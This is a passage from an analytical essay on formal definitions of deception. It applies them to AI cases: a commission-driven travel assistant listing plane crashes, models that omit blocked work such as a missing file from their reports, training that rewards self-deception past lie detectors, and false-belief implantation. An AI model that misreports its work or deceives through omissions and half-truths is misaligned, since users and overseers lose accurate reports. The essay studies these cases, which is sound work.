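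One could judge silences by what $T$ is entitled to expect, and everything else by comparison with an honest policy. But the formal models don't specify which of $S$'s actions is the silent one, so the modeller has to label it and write down what $T$ may expect before applying the definition to an omission. This is easier for a commercial assistant than for a friend, because its developer can publish a list of what the assistant will report.

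### The unread report again

In 2022, Ward and colleagues suggested that a definition based on honesty would exclude the AI that withholds a report it has never read. The 2023 definition doesn't exclude it. An example is the equilibrium in which an attack has probability 0.3, $S$ withholds the report, and $T$ launches only if it receives a report of an attack. Here $\phi$ is the proposition that no attack is coming, and we assume the report is accurate.

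1. Withholding is worth 1 to $S$ and revealing is worth 0.4. If $T$ were certain not to launch even when an attack was coming, revealing would be worth 1 too. When no attack is coming, $T$ wouldn't launch after reading the report, so no guarantee is needed. $S$ therefore intends that $T$ not launch, but only when an attack is coming.
2. $T$ doesn't launch, which is what it would do if it knew $\phi$ to be true, and it would launch if it knew $\phi$ to be false. So $T$ believes $\phi$, and when an attack is coming this belief is false.
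3. If $S$ had known that an attack was coming, it would have withheld the report, as it does now. Believing $\phi$ would require it to act differently in that case, so $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

All three conditions hold, and $S$ deceives $T$ three times in ten. This result differs from what was hoped for in 2022 because an $S$ that has observed nothing can meet the third condition as easily as a liar can.

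Requiring $S$ to believe that $\phi$ is *false*, as the traditional definition does, seems the natural repair, but whether it works depends on how $S$ breaks a tie. If $S$ knew that no attack was coming, it would get 1 whether or not it revealed the report. If it would still withhold the report, its conduct doesn't depend on what the report says, so it has no belief either way and the repair excludes the case. If it would reveal the harmless report, then by withholding now it acts as though it knew that an attack was coming, and would have acted otherwise had it known that none was. It then counts as believing in an attack that it has every reason to think unlikely, and the repair doesn't exclude the case.

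Requiring that $S$ *observe* whether $\phi$ is true excludes the case regardless of how the tie is broken. But it would also exclude cases where $S$ could have read the report and deliberately did not.

### True statements that mislead

A travel assistant earns a commission on car hire. A customer who wants the safer way to make a long journey asks whether to fly or drive. The assistant replies with a list of real plane crashes, with correct dates and death tolls, and the customer hires a car, although flying would have been much safer.

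A definition that looked for false statements would find none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Chisholm and Feehan's account of what it is to state something: roughly, to use an expression that has a standard use for expressing that proposition, intending the listener to recognise that use. The assistant stated that certain planes had crashed. It did not state that driving was safer, because the customer worked that out herself. (Silence isn't a statement at all on this account, so a definition of this kind would miss pure omissions too.)

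The 2023 definition depends instead on what the customer ends up believing. Let $\phi$ be the proposition that driving is safer. She drives, and would have flown had she known that $\phi$ was false, so she believes $\phi$. The assistant would have listed the crashes whether or not $\phi$ was true, so it does not believe $\phi$. It could instead have given the accident rates for both driving and flying, and she would then have flown. If she were certain to hire a car, giving the rates would have served the assistant equally well, so it intends the hire. The definition therefore correctly classifies the reply as deception, without requiring any sentence in it to be false.

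The definition is less able to explain what is wrong with the list, because it also counts as deceptive a concert organiser who posts an accurate forecast and is unlucky with the weather. A graded measure of belief would clear the organiser but still count the list as deceptive, because a customer who went from 80 per cent sure that flying was safer to 30 per cent sure has moved away from the truth. The yes-or-no definition also excludes the case of a customer whom the list simply frightens. If she would have driven even after seeing the accident rates, the list influenced her through fear, and she has no false belief in the behavioural sense.

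The 2022 definition misses the travel assistant because it assumes that the customer knows the assistant's policy. Suppose flying is safer on nine journeys in ten, and the assistant can either list crashes or give the true rates. A customer who knows that it always lists crashes learns nothing from the list, and flies. The assistant can then do better by giving the true rates on the one journey in ten where driving is safer, but it cannot use the list to get her to drive on the other nine. It has no deception incentive at any equilibrium of this game. However, many people don't allow for how evidence was selected, and selective evidence works on them.

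### What the benchmarks test

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on Chisholm and Feehan to classify misleading output from language models by three mechanisms. *Fabrication* produces false content, *omission* leaves out relevant true information, and *pragmatic distortion* misleads with true statements through framing, emphasis or implication. They also classify the output by what it misrepresents (such as facts about the world, or the model's own confidence or abilities) and by how far it serves a goal. The list of crashes is pragmatic distortion whether the assistant picked up the habit from its training text or chose the list for the sake of the commission.

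Shi and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 50 benchmarks and found that all 50 test fabrication, while nine test omission. Only three cover pragmatic distortion, none as the main subject. One of these has a category for misdirection in a social deduction game, another tests whether models affirm a user's framing of a situation, and the third includes unethical persuasion strategies. A model could therefore improve its scores on most of these benchmarks by replacing falsehoods with omissions and half-truths. Shi and colleagues suggest that a strategically deceptive system might prefer pragmatic distortion because it is the hardest mechanism to detect and penalise.

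They attribute the shortage of omission tests to the need to specify what the model should have said, which is the baseline problem in practice. To test for pragmatic distortion, the tester must also judge what a reader would infer. They propose giving every factual benchmark parallel versions that check whether the model reports all relevant facts and whether it frames them fairly. That would help, but requiring "all relevant facts" comes close to requiring full disclosure. Unless someone defines relevance case by case, a negotiating agent would lose marks for not revealing its client's limit.

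### The missing file

In November 2026, OpenAI released the language models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI classes this as deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed tests on coding and on a broken search tool under the avoidance of deceptive interactions with users.

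Deciding whether the label is right takes more than a count of omissions. Applying the 2022 definition requires knowing whether the model gets a higher reward for a report that leaves out the missing file than for one that mentions it, for instance because graders in training gave lower marks to work with admitted gaps. If both reports get the same reward, there is no inferior policy and no deception incentive. It also requires knowing whether users would act differently if they knew the file was missing, and whether they already allow for such omissions, as some may now that OpenAI has published the result.

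Applying the 2023 definition requires facts about the particular occasion. To test for intention, an experimenter could tell the model that the user has already accepted the work, whatever the report says, and see whether the report now mentions the file. If it does, the model was probably leaving the file out to get the work accepted. If it doesn't, the result shows little, because the model loses nothing by leaving the file out. The definition also requires that the user acted as though nothing had gone wrong. A test in which no user makes a decision can show at most an attempt to deceive.

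Whether a report is deceptive also depends on what the model believed. A model that invents a stand-in for the missing file is acting as though it knew the original was gone. A model that overlooked the error message, but would have reported the problem if it had noticed, counts as believing there was no problem, so its report is an honest mistake.

Under either definition, someone also has to decide what a report should include. On a long task, a coding agent may have dozens of commands fail and fix most of the failures in seconds. Listing them all would make the important one hard to find. Users can reasonably expect to be told about obstacles that make the result differ from what they asked for, as a missing input file often will.

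OpenAI adds that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. We would expect this if the models mostly had a different idea of what a report should contain. It is also compatible with a model that gains something from hiding obstacles but gains more from following instructions. Omissions that persist under the instructions are stronger candidates for deception, since the model has been told explicitly what the user expects to hear.

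## Self-deception and chosen ignorance

Any definition of deception that excuses speakers who believe what they say also excuses speakers who keep themselves ignorant so that they can believe it. Under the 2023 definition, for example, a coding agent makes an honest mistake if it overlooks an error message, and also if it has learned not to look at error messages because its reports get better marks when it doesn't know about them.

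Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if, for every proposition $\phi$,

$$\text{states}(\phi) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(\phi).$$

Ward and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that honesty-based definitions have a loophole. A system that would gain by saying something false can count as honest either by telling the truth or by coming to believe the falsehood.

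### Do self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves?

People also come to believe convenient falsehoods, but philosophers disagree about how. On the traditional model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets herself to believe the opposite. The model leads to two paradoxes. She would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and she would have to fall for a trick she knew she was playing.

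Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, avoids both paradoxes by denying that self-deceivers need to intend to deceive themselves. He argues that wanting something to be true can bias how people notice, remember and interpret the evidence. In one experiment he cites, students read an article claiming that caffeine gives women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little, and men did not show this pattern. The difference between the women disappeared when the reported hazards were modest. Mele sees no need to suppose that any of the women meant to deceive themselves.

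Critics reply that bias alone can't explain why a strong desire distorts some beliefs and not others, or explain people who seem to know the truth at some level, such as a student who insists she is doing well but never looks at her marks. Lynch (2017) takes a middle position in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, arguing that self-deceivers end up deceived through their own intentional actions, but without intending to deceive themselves.

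If Mele is right, a definition that requires an intention behind the false belief will miss many cases of self-deception. The behavioural test of intention might still detect some of them, since a bias that disappears when it no longer benefits the agent would look the same as a plan.

Self-deception may also help people deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that it evolved for this purpose, because people who believe their own story don't give off the cues of a conscious liar. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This supports the idea that self-belief influences observers, but not that it evolved to do so. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the idea to AI,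 arguing that checking a system's internal beliefs for dishonesty would not expose a system that believed its own flattering account of itself.

### The untested product

A speaker can also stay sincere, without any bias, by choosing not to find out the truth. Suppose a product works with probability 0.7. An adviser, $S$, earns 1 for each sale and can test the product at no cost before giving advice. $S$ always reports sincerely, so it recommends the product if, given what it knows, the product probably works, and otherwise warns the buyer, $T$. $T$ can't tell whether $S$ ran the test, and follows its advice. $T$ gains 1 from buying a working product and loses 1 from a faulty one.

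| | $S$ tests | $S$ doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 70% | 100% |
| Chance that $T$ buys a faulty product | 0% | 30% |
| $S$ expects | 0.7 | 1 |
| $T$ expects | 0.7 | 0.4 |

$S$ therefore doesn't test, and misleads three buyers in ten without ever saying anything it thinks is untrue.

Suppose the product is faulty. $T$ buys it, and would not have done so had he known, so he falsely believes that it works. But $S$ also believes this in the behavioural sense, because it acts as it would if it knew that the product worked, and would have warned $T$ had it known otherwise. The definition of deception requires that $S$ does not believe $\phi$, so the recommendation counts as an honest mistake, like the tennis umpire's wrong call.

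Unlike the umpire, who didn't choose to see badly in order to influence the players, $S$ chose not to test because of the effect on $T$. If $T$ were certain to buy, testing would be worth 1 to $S$, the same as not testing. Guaranteeing the purchase makes a difference only when the product is faulty, so by the 2024 formula $S$ intends the purchase in exactly the cases where it misleads $T$. If the test were certain to reveal nothing about a faulty product, testing would again be worth 1, so $S$ also intends its own ignorance, as a means to the purchase.

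This is hard to capture with a definition of intention that covers only one decision, because $S$ decides both whether to test and what to report. The test affects $T$ only through the later report, so the value of testing depends on what we hold fixed about that report. If we hold the *words* of the recommendation fixed, $T$ buys whether or not $S$ tests, and $S$ has no reason to avoid the test. If we hold fixed the *rule* of reporting sincerely, $S$ loses three sales in ten by testing. Only this second comparison explains why $S$ skips the test. A definition covering several decisions would have to specify which comparison to use, and whether a sincere belief at the time of the report excuses the earlier choice not to test.

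A designer can remove the motive to avoid testing without settling any of this. If $S$ had to give back its commission on faulty products, not testing would be worth 0.7, the same as testing, and any further penalty would make testing better.

### Judging the whole policy, or requiring an inquiry

One way to repair the definition is to treat testing and reporting as a single policy and ask why $S$ follows it. This shows that $S$ intends the purchase, but $S$ still believes that the product works when recommending it. The condition on belief therefore has to change too, so that a belief excuses $S$ only if $S$ did not intend the ignorance behind it. With both changes, $S$ counts as deceiving $T$ whenever the product is faulty.

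The alternative is to add a duty to inquire. $S$'s belief would then be no excuse if $S$ owed $T$ an inquiry that would have corrected it. Evans and colleagues propose a similar standard, *negligent falsehood*, which covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this, whatever its reasons for making them. They add that even a statement that is probably true can be unacceptable if it suggests much more confidence than it deserves. An unqualified "it works" could well be unacceptable for this reason if the probability is only 70 per cent.

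*Beyond Willful Ignorance* describes a related doctrine in criminal law that allows American federal courts to treat wilfully ignorant defendants as knowing wrongdoers. An excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) gives the example of a chief executive who suspects fraud in his company's emissions tests, turns down an offer to investigate, and orders his advisers never to mention it again. His ignorance would not be a defence if prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud.

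The two repairs can give different results. Suppose an adviser who gains nothing from sales skips the test out of laziness. He breaks a duty to inquire, but he doesn't intend the purchase, so he doesn't count as deceptive if we judge his whole policy. That seems right, since most people would call him careless rather than deceitful, although his buyers are no better off than if he had deceived them.

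In a contrasting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and forges others, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators look into it a year later, she consults the forged records and sincerely concludes that she wasn't involved. A duty to inquire doesn't help here, because she has already destroyed the evidence that would have corrected her. Judging her whole policy identifies the deception, because she forged the records to mislead.

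A duty to inquire also needs limits. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes criminal defence lawyers who rarely ask their clients whether they did it and frame their questions narrowly to preserve deniability. *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that lawyers and doctors can be justified in cultivating ignorance about whether a client or patient is telling the truth. On this account, contrived ignorance is culpable only when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified.

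Judging the whole policy needs a similar limit. Suppose the test costs 100. $S$ would skip it even if $T$ were certain to buy, but skipping it also increases sales. If the diagram has a variable for the cost, testing becomes as good as not testing only when $S$ is guaranteed both the saving and the purchase. $S$ therefore counts as intending both, and as deceiving $T$ by skipping a test that nobody would expect it to run. Excusing justified ignorance fixes this, but requires deciding which ignorance is justified, just as judging an omission requires deciding what the target is entitled to hear.

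With that exception, judging the whole policy seems closer to what people mean by deception. The duty to inquire is a more practical standard for commercial systems, because a regulator can apply it without working out why a system failed to check.

$T$ can also protect himself by asking $S$ whether it tested the product, since a sincere adviser has to say no. Evans and colleagues call such follow-up questioning *truthfulness amplification*, and one of their examples is asking whether you would significantly change your mind after a day of independent research on the topic. Follow-up questions work on $S$ because it knows that it hasn't tested the product. The philosopher Richard Holton similarly distinguishes the wilfully ignorant, who can readily admit to ignoring evidence, from the self-deceived, who are also wrong about how they reached their belief. The forgetful official would give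 sincere but wrong answers to every follow-up question.

### Beliefs that training produces

An AI system can come to believe something false without having made any earlier choice. Suppose developers train an adviser with a reward of 1 for each sale and a penalty of 1 whenever a lie detector finds that it has contradicted its own beliefs. If the product is faulty, a warning earns 0, and a lie that makes the sale earns 1 − 1 = 0. A false recommendation that makes the sale earns 1 if the adviser believes it. Evans and colleagues warned that training could unintentionally reward delusion in this way.

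Under the 2023 definition, an adviser that came to believe its recommendations would not be deceiving anyone. Judging its whole policy wouldn't change this, because the adviser never chose its beliefs. A duty to inquire would help only if the adviser could still find the evidence and weigh it properly.

The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied did not deceive itself. After it was trained for customer satisfaction, the association between the facts it had and the claims it made fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 1 is a perfect association. But they conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The training included no lie detector, so it gave the model no reason to believe its own claims.

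Other kinds of training do appear to change what models believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented a falsehood as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The trained models often relied on the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and kept to it through four rounds of debate with another model. Their belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, broke down more easily. That gives a buyer little protection, since a false claim about a new product contradicts no basic science.

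Evans and colleagues thought delusion would be especially easy to exploit if a developer could change a system's beliefs on demand. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) partly achieved this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which aimed to improve safety tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, placing each fact in a tag before its document. When they then put a new false fact in the tag, the trained model acted on it without citing the prompt on 86 per cent of simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. These beliefs were less robust to challenge than beliefs produced by training on a single fact.

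Suppose a seller uses this method to make an assistant believe that a phone is waterproof. The assistant doesn't deceive the customers, but the seller does, because he intends the sales and knows the claim is false. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company's spokesperson believes a statement that other staff know is false.

It is harder to say who deceives the customers if a developer merely rewards sales and never learns what the assistant believes. The developer intends the sales but not the customers' false belief. If deception requires $S$ to intend the false belief, as the bookseller's case suggested, then nobody deceives the customers, even though the assistant acquired its own belief because holding it increased phone sales.

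### The zealot

The adviser who skips the test counts as honest because it would have warned the buyer had it known the truth. The same clause in Ward and colleagues' definition of belief leads to the opposite error for a zealot, who counts as deceptive although he is sincere. Suppose a man is convinced that a useless herbal remedy cures arthritis, and persuades others to buy it. He is so devoted to the movement behind the remedy that he would recommend it even if he knew it didn't work.

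He would have said the same thing had he known the truth, so under the 2023 definition he does not believe in the remedy. He intends his followers to buy it, and they falsely believe that it works, so he counts as deceiving them. Most people would say that he is sincere but mistaken. He isn't lying now, although his willingness to lie in other circumstances reflects badly on him.

The definition does not make this error about everyone who is immune to evidence. It concerns what a person would do if he *knew* the proposition was false, however he came to know it. A man who would dismiss every clinical trial still counts as believing in the remedy if he would stop recommending it once he somehow learned it was useless.

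Dropping the clause would make things worse. The weak army in the war game defends just as a strong one would, so without the clause it would count as believing it was strong, and its bluff would no longer count as deception.

A better solution is to look at more of what $S$ does. The zealot takes the remedy himself and gives it to his children, and he would do neither if he knew it was useless. The weak army may defend its border while quietly preparing to evacuate. Slocum and colleagues similarly check whether a model applies a false fact in its work as well as repeating it.

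But a person's actions may not all suggest the same belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Amélie Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes that she does not have cancer, yet draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that suggest a farewell. Some philosophers infer that she doesn't really believe this. Mele thinks that she may believe it while also thinking there is a significant chance that she is ill. If she assured an employer that she was healthy, whether she deceived him would depend on which of her actions we used to infer her beliefs.

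## Deception defined by its effects, with no model of the target's beliefs

Some harmless butterflies have the wing pattern of a poisonous species, and birds leave them alone because of it. Biologists call this deception, although the butterfly presumably has no beliefs about birds. Some philosophers also count such cases as deception because they define it by what a signal does to the receiver and who gains from it.

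The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Signals* (2010), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. The signal is deceptive if the sender sends misinformation systematically and benefits from it at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each party would have got had the receiver known the actual state (Fallis and Lewis 2019, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*). The probabilities need not be anyone's beliefs, because Skyrms wanted the theory to cover even bacteria.

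### A mimic in a two-state game

Suppose a bird meets poisonous orange butterflies, harmless orange butterflies and harmless brown moths equally often. It gains 1 by eating a harmless insect and loses 1.5 by eating a poisonous one. An insect gains 1 if the bird leaves it alone. The state is whether the insect is harmless or poisonous, and the signal is its colour.

| | Before seeing the colour | Orange | Brown |
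|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the insect is harmless | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value of eating it | 1/6 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Bird's best choice | Eat | Leave | Eat |

When a harmless butterfly shows its orange wings, the probability that it is harmless falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The butterfly gets a payoff of 1 and the bird gets 0. If the bird had known the truth, these payoffs would have been reversed. The whole species is orange, so the signal is systematic. The butterfly therefore counts as deceiving the bird, which is the verdict biologists want.

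Fallis and Lewis object that raising the probability of a false state doesn't always mislead the receiver. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a player lifts the third and finds nothing. The player's probability for each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has risen, but the player has still learned something. Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

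This repair has the awkward result that some mimicry doesn't count as misleading. Suppose the bird's game has three states instead of two: poisonous butterfly, harmless butterfly and moth. Orange wings now rule out the moth and raise the probability of each of the other two from 1/3 to 1/2, as in the cup game. When the insect is a harmless butterfly, the bird's probabilities have become more accurate, so the wings don't mislead it. Fallis and Lewis accept this result in the similar case of female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate another species' mating signal and eat the males that respond. They call the signal sneaky but not deceptive once the males' responses have adjusted to the risk.

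But the insects are the same in both versions of the bird's game. The wings mislead the bird about whether its prey is harmless, while informing it about which species it may be facing. The first question seems the right one, since the bird has to decide whether to eat. Likewise, the firefly's signal makes a male more confident that a mate is waiting when none is. In a separate paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis proposed a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead its victims.

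A different problem arises if there are no moths. Every insect is then orange, so the bird learns nothing from the colour, and the chance that an insect is harmless stays at 1/2. Under Skyrms's definition, there is no misinformation, although the harmless butterflies survive only because the bird can't tell them from the others. The definition fails in the war game for the same reason. A weak army that always defends leaves its opponent's estimate of the chance that it is strong unchanged at 0.9.

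### Benefit compared with what?

Fallis and Lewis also show that a signal can meet Skyrms's test of benefit by accident. In one of their games, a female animal is terrestrial or amphibious with equal probability, and a male chooses where to mate after receiving her signal. If she is amphibious, the payoffs are:

| Male's choice | Female gets | Male gets |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 4 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 10 |
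| Beach | 12 | 6 |

Amphibious females sometimes send the signal that terrestrial ones usually send. This lowers the probability that the female is amphibious from 1/2 to 1/3, and the male chooses land. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 0 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition this is deception. But she could send a neutral signal that would lead him to choose the beach and give her 12. The 4 she gets from the misleading signal is less than the 4.5 that amphibious females average, so natural selection would make that signal rarer. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it may be a mere mistake. A benefit shows that a signal is no accident only if the benefit helps explain why the sender keeps sending it.

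Skyrms's baseline can also make a compromise look like exploitation. In another of their games, the female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. The first two types send the same signal, and the male takes them to the beach, where he gets 8 instead of the 10 he could get if he knew the female's type. Skyrms's definition counts their signal as deceptive. Yet with these signals the male averages 8.7 and the females get 10, compared with averages of 6.7 and 4 with no signals. Martínez similarly objects in *Deception as cooperation* that perfectly cooperative ways of sharing a communication channel count as deceptive under Skyrms's account.

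Under a different test, proposed by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. The mimic qualifies because, with the payoffs above, the bird goes back to eating orange insects once harmless ones outnumber poisonous ones by more than three to two. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, find the same kind of dependence on frequency in a model where senders gain by misleading receivers about a coin toss. Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe the reports, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. But Fallis and Lewis give a version of the three-type game in which an amphibious female's signal raises the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 7/9. If amphibious females sent it more often, the male would stop going to the beach, so this informative signal counts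 as deceptive under Godfrey-Smith's test.

### Sobel's comparison between messages

The economist Joel Sobel avoids the difficulty with the war game by comparing a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, writes $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the receiver's beliefs after message $m$. In state $\theta$, the message $m$ is deceptive if there is another available message $n$, after which the receiver would give $\theta$ some positive probability, such that

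$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,$$

where $\rho$ is some set of beliefs that gives the truth no probability at all. In words, $m$ leaves the receiver with the beliefs that $n$ would have produced, diluted with falsehood.

In the war game, suppose that $T$ would take a retreat as proof that $S$ is weak. After $S$ defends, $T$ assigns probability 0.1 to $S$ being weak. This belief is a mixture, with weight 0.1 on what $T$ would believe after a retreat and weight 0.9 on the false belief that $S$ is strong, so a weak $S$ that defends deceives $T$. If $T$ held the same beliefs whatever $S$ did, there would be no deception. Sobel rejects the receiver's prior beliefs as a baseline partly because under such a definition a message could be deceptive even if it has no influence on beliefs.

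The drawback of this definition is its breadth. It counts telling only part of the truth as deceptive whenever the sender could credibly tell all of it, so a house seller who doesn't reveal the lowest price she would accept deceives the buyer. SmartVault also counts as deceptive, because the human can't read the coordinates and is left at even odds, when a plain statement would settle the matter.

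Sobel deals with consequences separately. A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better outcome. A deceptive message is a *bluff* if the sender would have done better with a different action had the receiver known the truth. This definition of bluffing makes distinctions that otherwise required a definition of intention. A weak army facing an informed opponent would do better to retreat, so its defence is a bluff. The AI in SmartVault would give the coordinates even to a human who could see the diamond, so it is not bluffing.

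The substitute fails when the message itself does not affect the speaker's payoff. If the hotel customer already knew that forty rooms were free, no other message would serve the assistant better than saying that one was left, so the false statement does not count as a bluff. The behavioural test of intention has the same weakness.

Sobel says that deception requires a "theory of mind", a model the sender has of how the receiver will interpret messages. The formula itself doesn't require one, since an observer could work out the receiver's beliefs instead. But it does require that the sender have an available alternative, which a butterfly lacks because it can't change its wings.

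### The survey's functional definition

*AI Deception* adapts the biologists' approach to machines. Its formal definition has a signaller send a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if

1. the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, whether short-term or long-term, direct or indirect,
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, under some model of bounded rationality, and
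3. the belief is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief", even if it happens to be true.

The clause on gain excludes very little, because almost any reply that keeps a customer using a chatbot could count as producing an indirect, potential gain. The clause on rationality excludes more, because it requires the belief to explain the action, so a customer who pays because of a threat does not count as deceived.

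The clause on belief conflicts with the survey's summary, which requires false beliefs. Suppose a salesman tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, thinking that it isn't, but it is. The customer's belief differs from the salesman's, so the formal clauses count this as deception, while the summary and the traditional definition do not. The formal clause gives the better answer for the tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call. It does not count the call as deception, because the player's false belief matches the umpire's.

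The survey's definition avoids attributing intentions to the signaller but still relies on the signaller's beliefs, which also makes it hard to apply to the cases that inspired it. A butterfly has no belief that could differ from the bird's, and we need not suppose that a recommender system that registers only clicks has one either. For *sustained* deception over many steps, the survey compares the receiver's beliefs with the truth instead, which would cover both cases.

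The survey is more useful on how to tell a strategy from a hallucination. It gives three observable marks of strategy: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, it recurs in similar contexts, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. The recommender's misleading headlines have all three. They earn clicks and so become more frequent, they recur, and they draw readers who would otherwise have scrolled past. A made-up citation that happens to please one user has only the third mark.

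### The variable for belief

Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition requires $S$ to intend $T$'s decision, but not to intend, or even represent, what $T$ believes. It can therefore cover a bluffer with no concept of belief. Suppose a program learns the war game by trial and error, storing only the average reward for defending and for retreating as each type. It learns to defend when weak because opponents hold off when they see it defend. If they held off whatever it did, further training would teach it to retreat when weak, so it intends that they hold off. The conditions on belief are met as before, so the program deceives its opponents when it is weak.

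The butterfly meets the conditions on belief in the same way. The bird acts as though the butterfly were poisonous, and the butterfly looks the same whether or not it is. But the butterfly has only one policy. Its wings would look the same even if birds were guaranteed to leave it alone, so it has no intention and therefore does not deceive the bird.

One could instead treat the butterflies' whole lineage as the agent. If birds stopped eating butterflies and orange pigment took a lot of energy to produce, the colour would probably fade over many generations. An auditor faces the same choice with an AI system whose developers have stopped training it, and has to decide whether the agent is the deployed system alone or the system together with its training. A deployed assistant that gives every customer the same false phrase may, judged alone, count as having no intention to deceive, but its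 training would have produced a different phrase if this one had not been rewarded.

Requiring $S$ to intend the false belief itself was the suggested repair for the bookseller, whose discount happened to suit a customer who had misread her ticket. But the verdict then depends on how the modeller draws the diagram, as it did for the hotel assistant. Suppose 20 per cent of readers click on an accurate headline and 50 per cent click on a misleading one, and the recommender earns 1 for each click. Three diagrams fit these numbers equally well:

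| Diagram | Outcome guaranteed | Accurate headline then earns | Is the false belief intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline → click | Click | 0.5 | The diagram has no variable for it |
| Headline → belief → click | False belief | 0.5 | Yes |
| Headline → belief, and headline → click | False belief | 0.2 | No |

In the last diagram, readers click because the headline is lurid, and the false belief is a by-product. Records of clicks can't distinguish this case from the one in the middle diagram, but experiments that vary what readers know could.

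Even the right diagram doesn't determine whether the recommender intends to cause a belief, because the 2024 account of intention applies to the agent's own model of the world. If that model contains only headlines and clicks, the recommender can't intend to cause a belief, even if its success depends on one. The behavioural version of the account uses the real environment instead, so under that version the recommender can have this intention.

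Combining the two approaches handles both cases better. $S$ would have to intend $T$'s decision, as in the 2023 definition, and the signal would have to move $T$'s probabilities away from the truth, as in Fallis and Lewis's version of Skyrms. The recommender meets both requirements if false belief draws the clicks. The bookseller doesn't, because a discount leaves his customer as sure as before that she is flying to Lisbon. The combined definition requires a measure of $T$'s beliefs that doesn't depend on the decision. It would also miss the war game unless the signal's effect were compared with that of another available signal, as Sobel proposes. And it still counts the concert organiser as a deceiver if her honest forecast makes a visitor less worried about rain and it then rains.

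### Measuring the listener's loss

The regret theory of Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, doesn't ask anything about the speaker's aims. It measures how much worse off the listener is for having listened:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[r_L(s, a_t) \mid b^0\big] - \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[r_L(s, a_t) \mid b^t\big],$$

where $r_L$ is the listener's reward in state $s$, $a_t$ is the listener's action at step $t$, $b^0$ is what the listener believed before the conversation and $b^t$ is what the listener believes during it. Positive regret means that the speaker is deceptive, and negative regret that the speaker is altruistic. (Abdulhai and colleagues print the two sums in the opposite order, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, but their explanation requires this one.) The reward can be the listener's practical success, the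 accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a mixture.

In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca. Suppose Luca needs a third bedroom and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the house has one. Viewing the house is worth 2 to him if it does and −3 if it doesn't, while staying at home is worth 0, so he would stay at home. Sam falsely tells him that it has a third bedroom, Luca becomes 90 per cent sure, and he goes. His task regret is 0 − (−3) = 3. If accuracy is the probability he assigns to the truth, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so his belief regret is 0.4.

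Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 5, in ten conversations from each of three situations. They then compared the ratings with each kind of regret, and with ratings by language models. The correlations were:

| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
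| Advice from a nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

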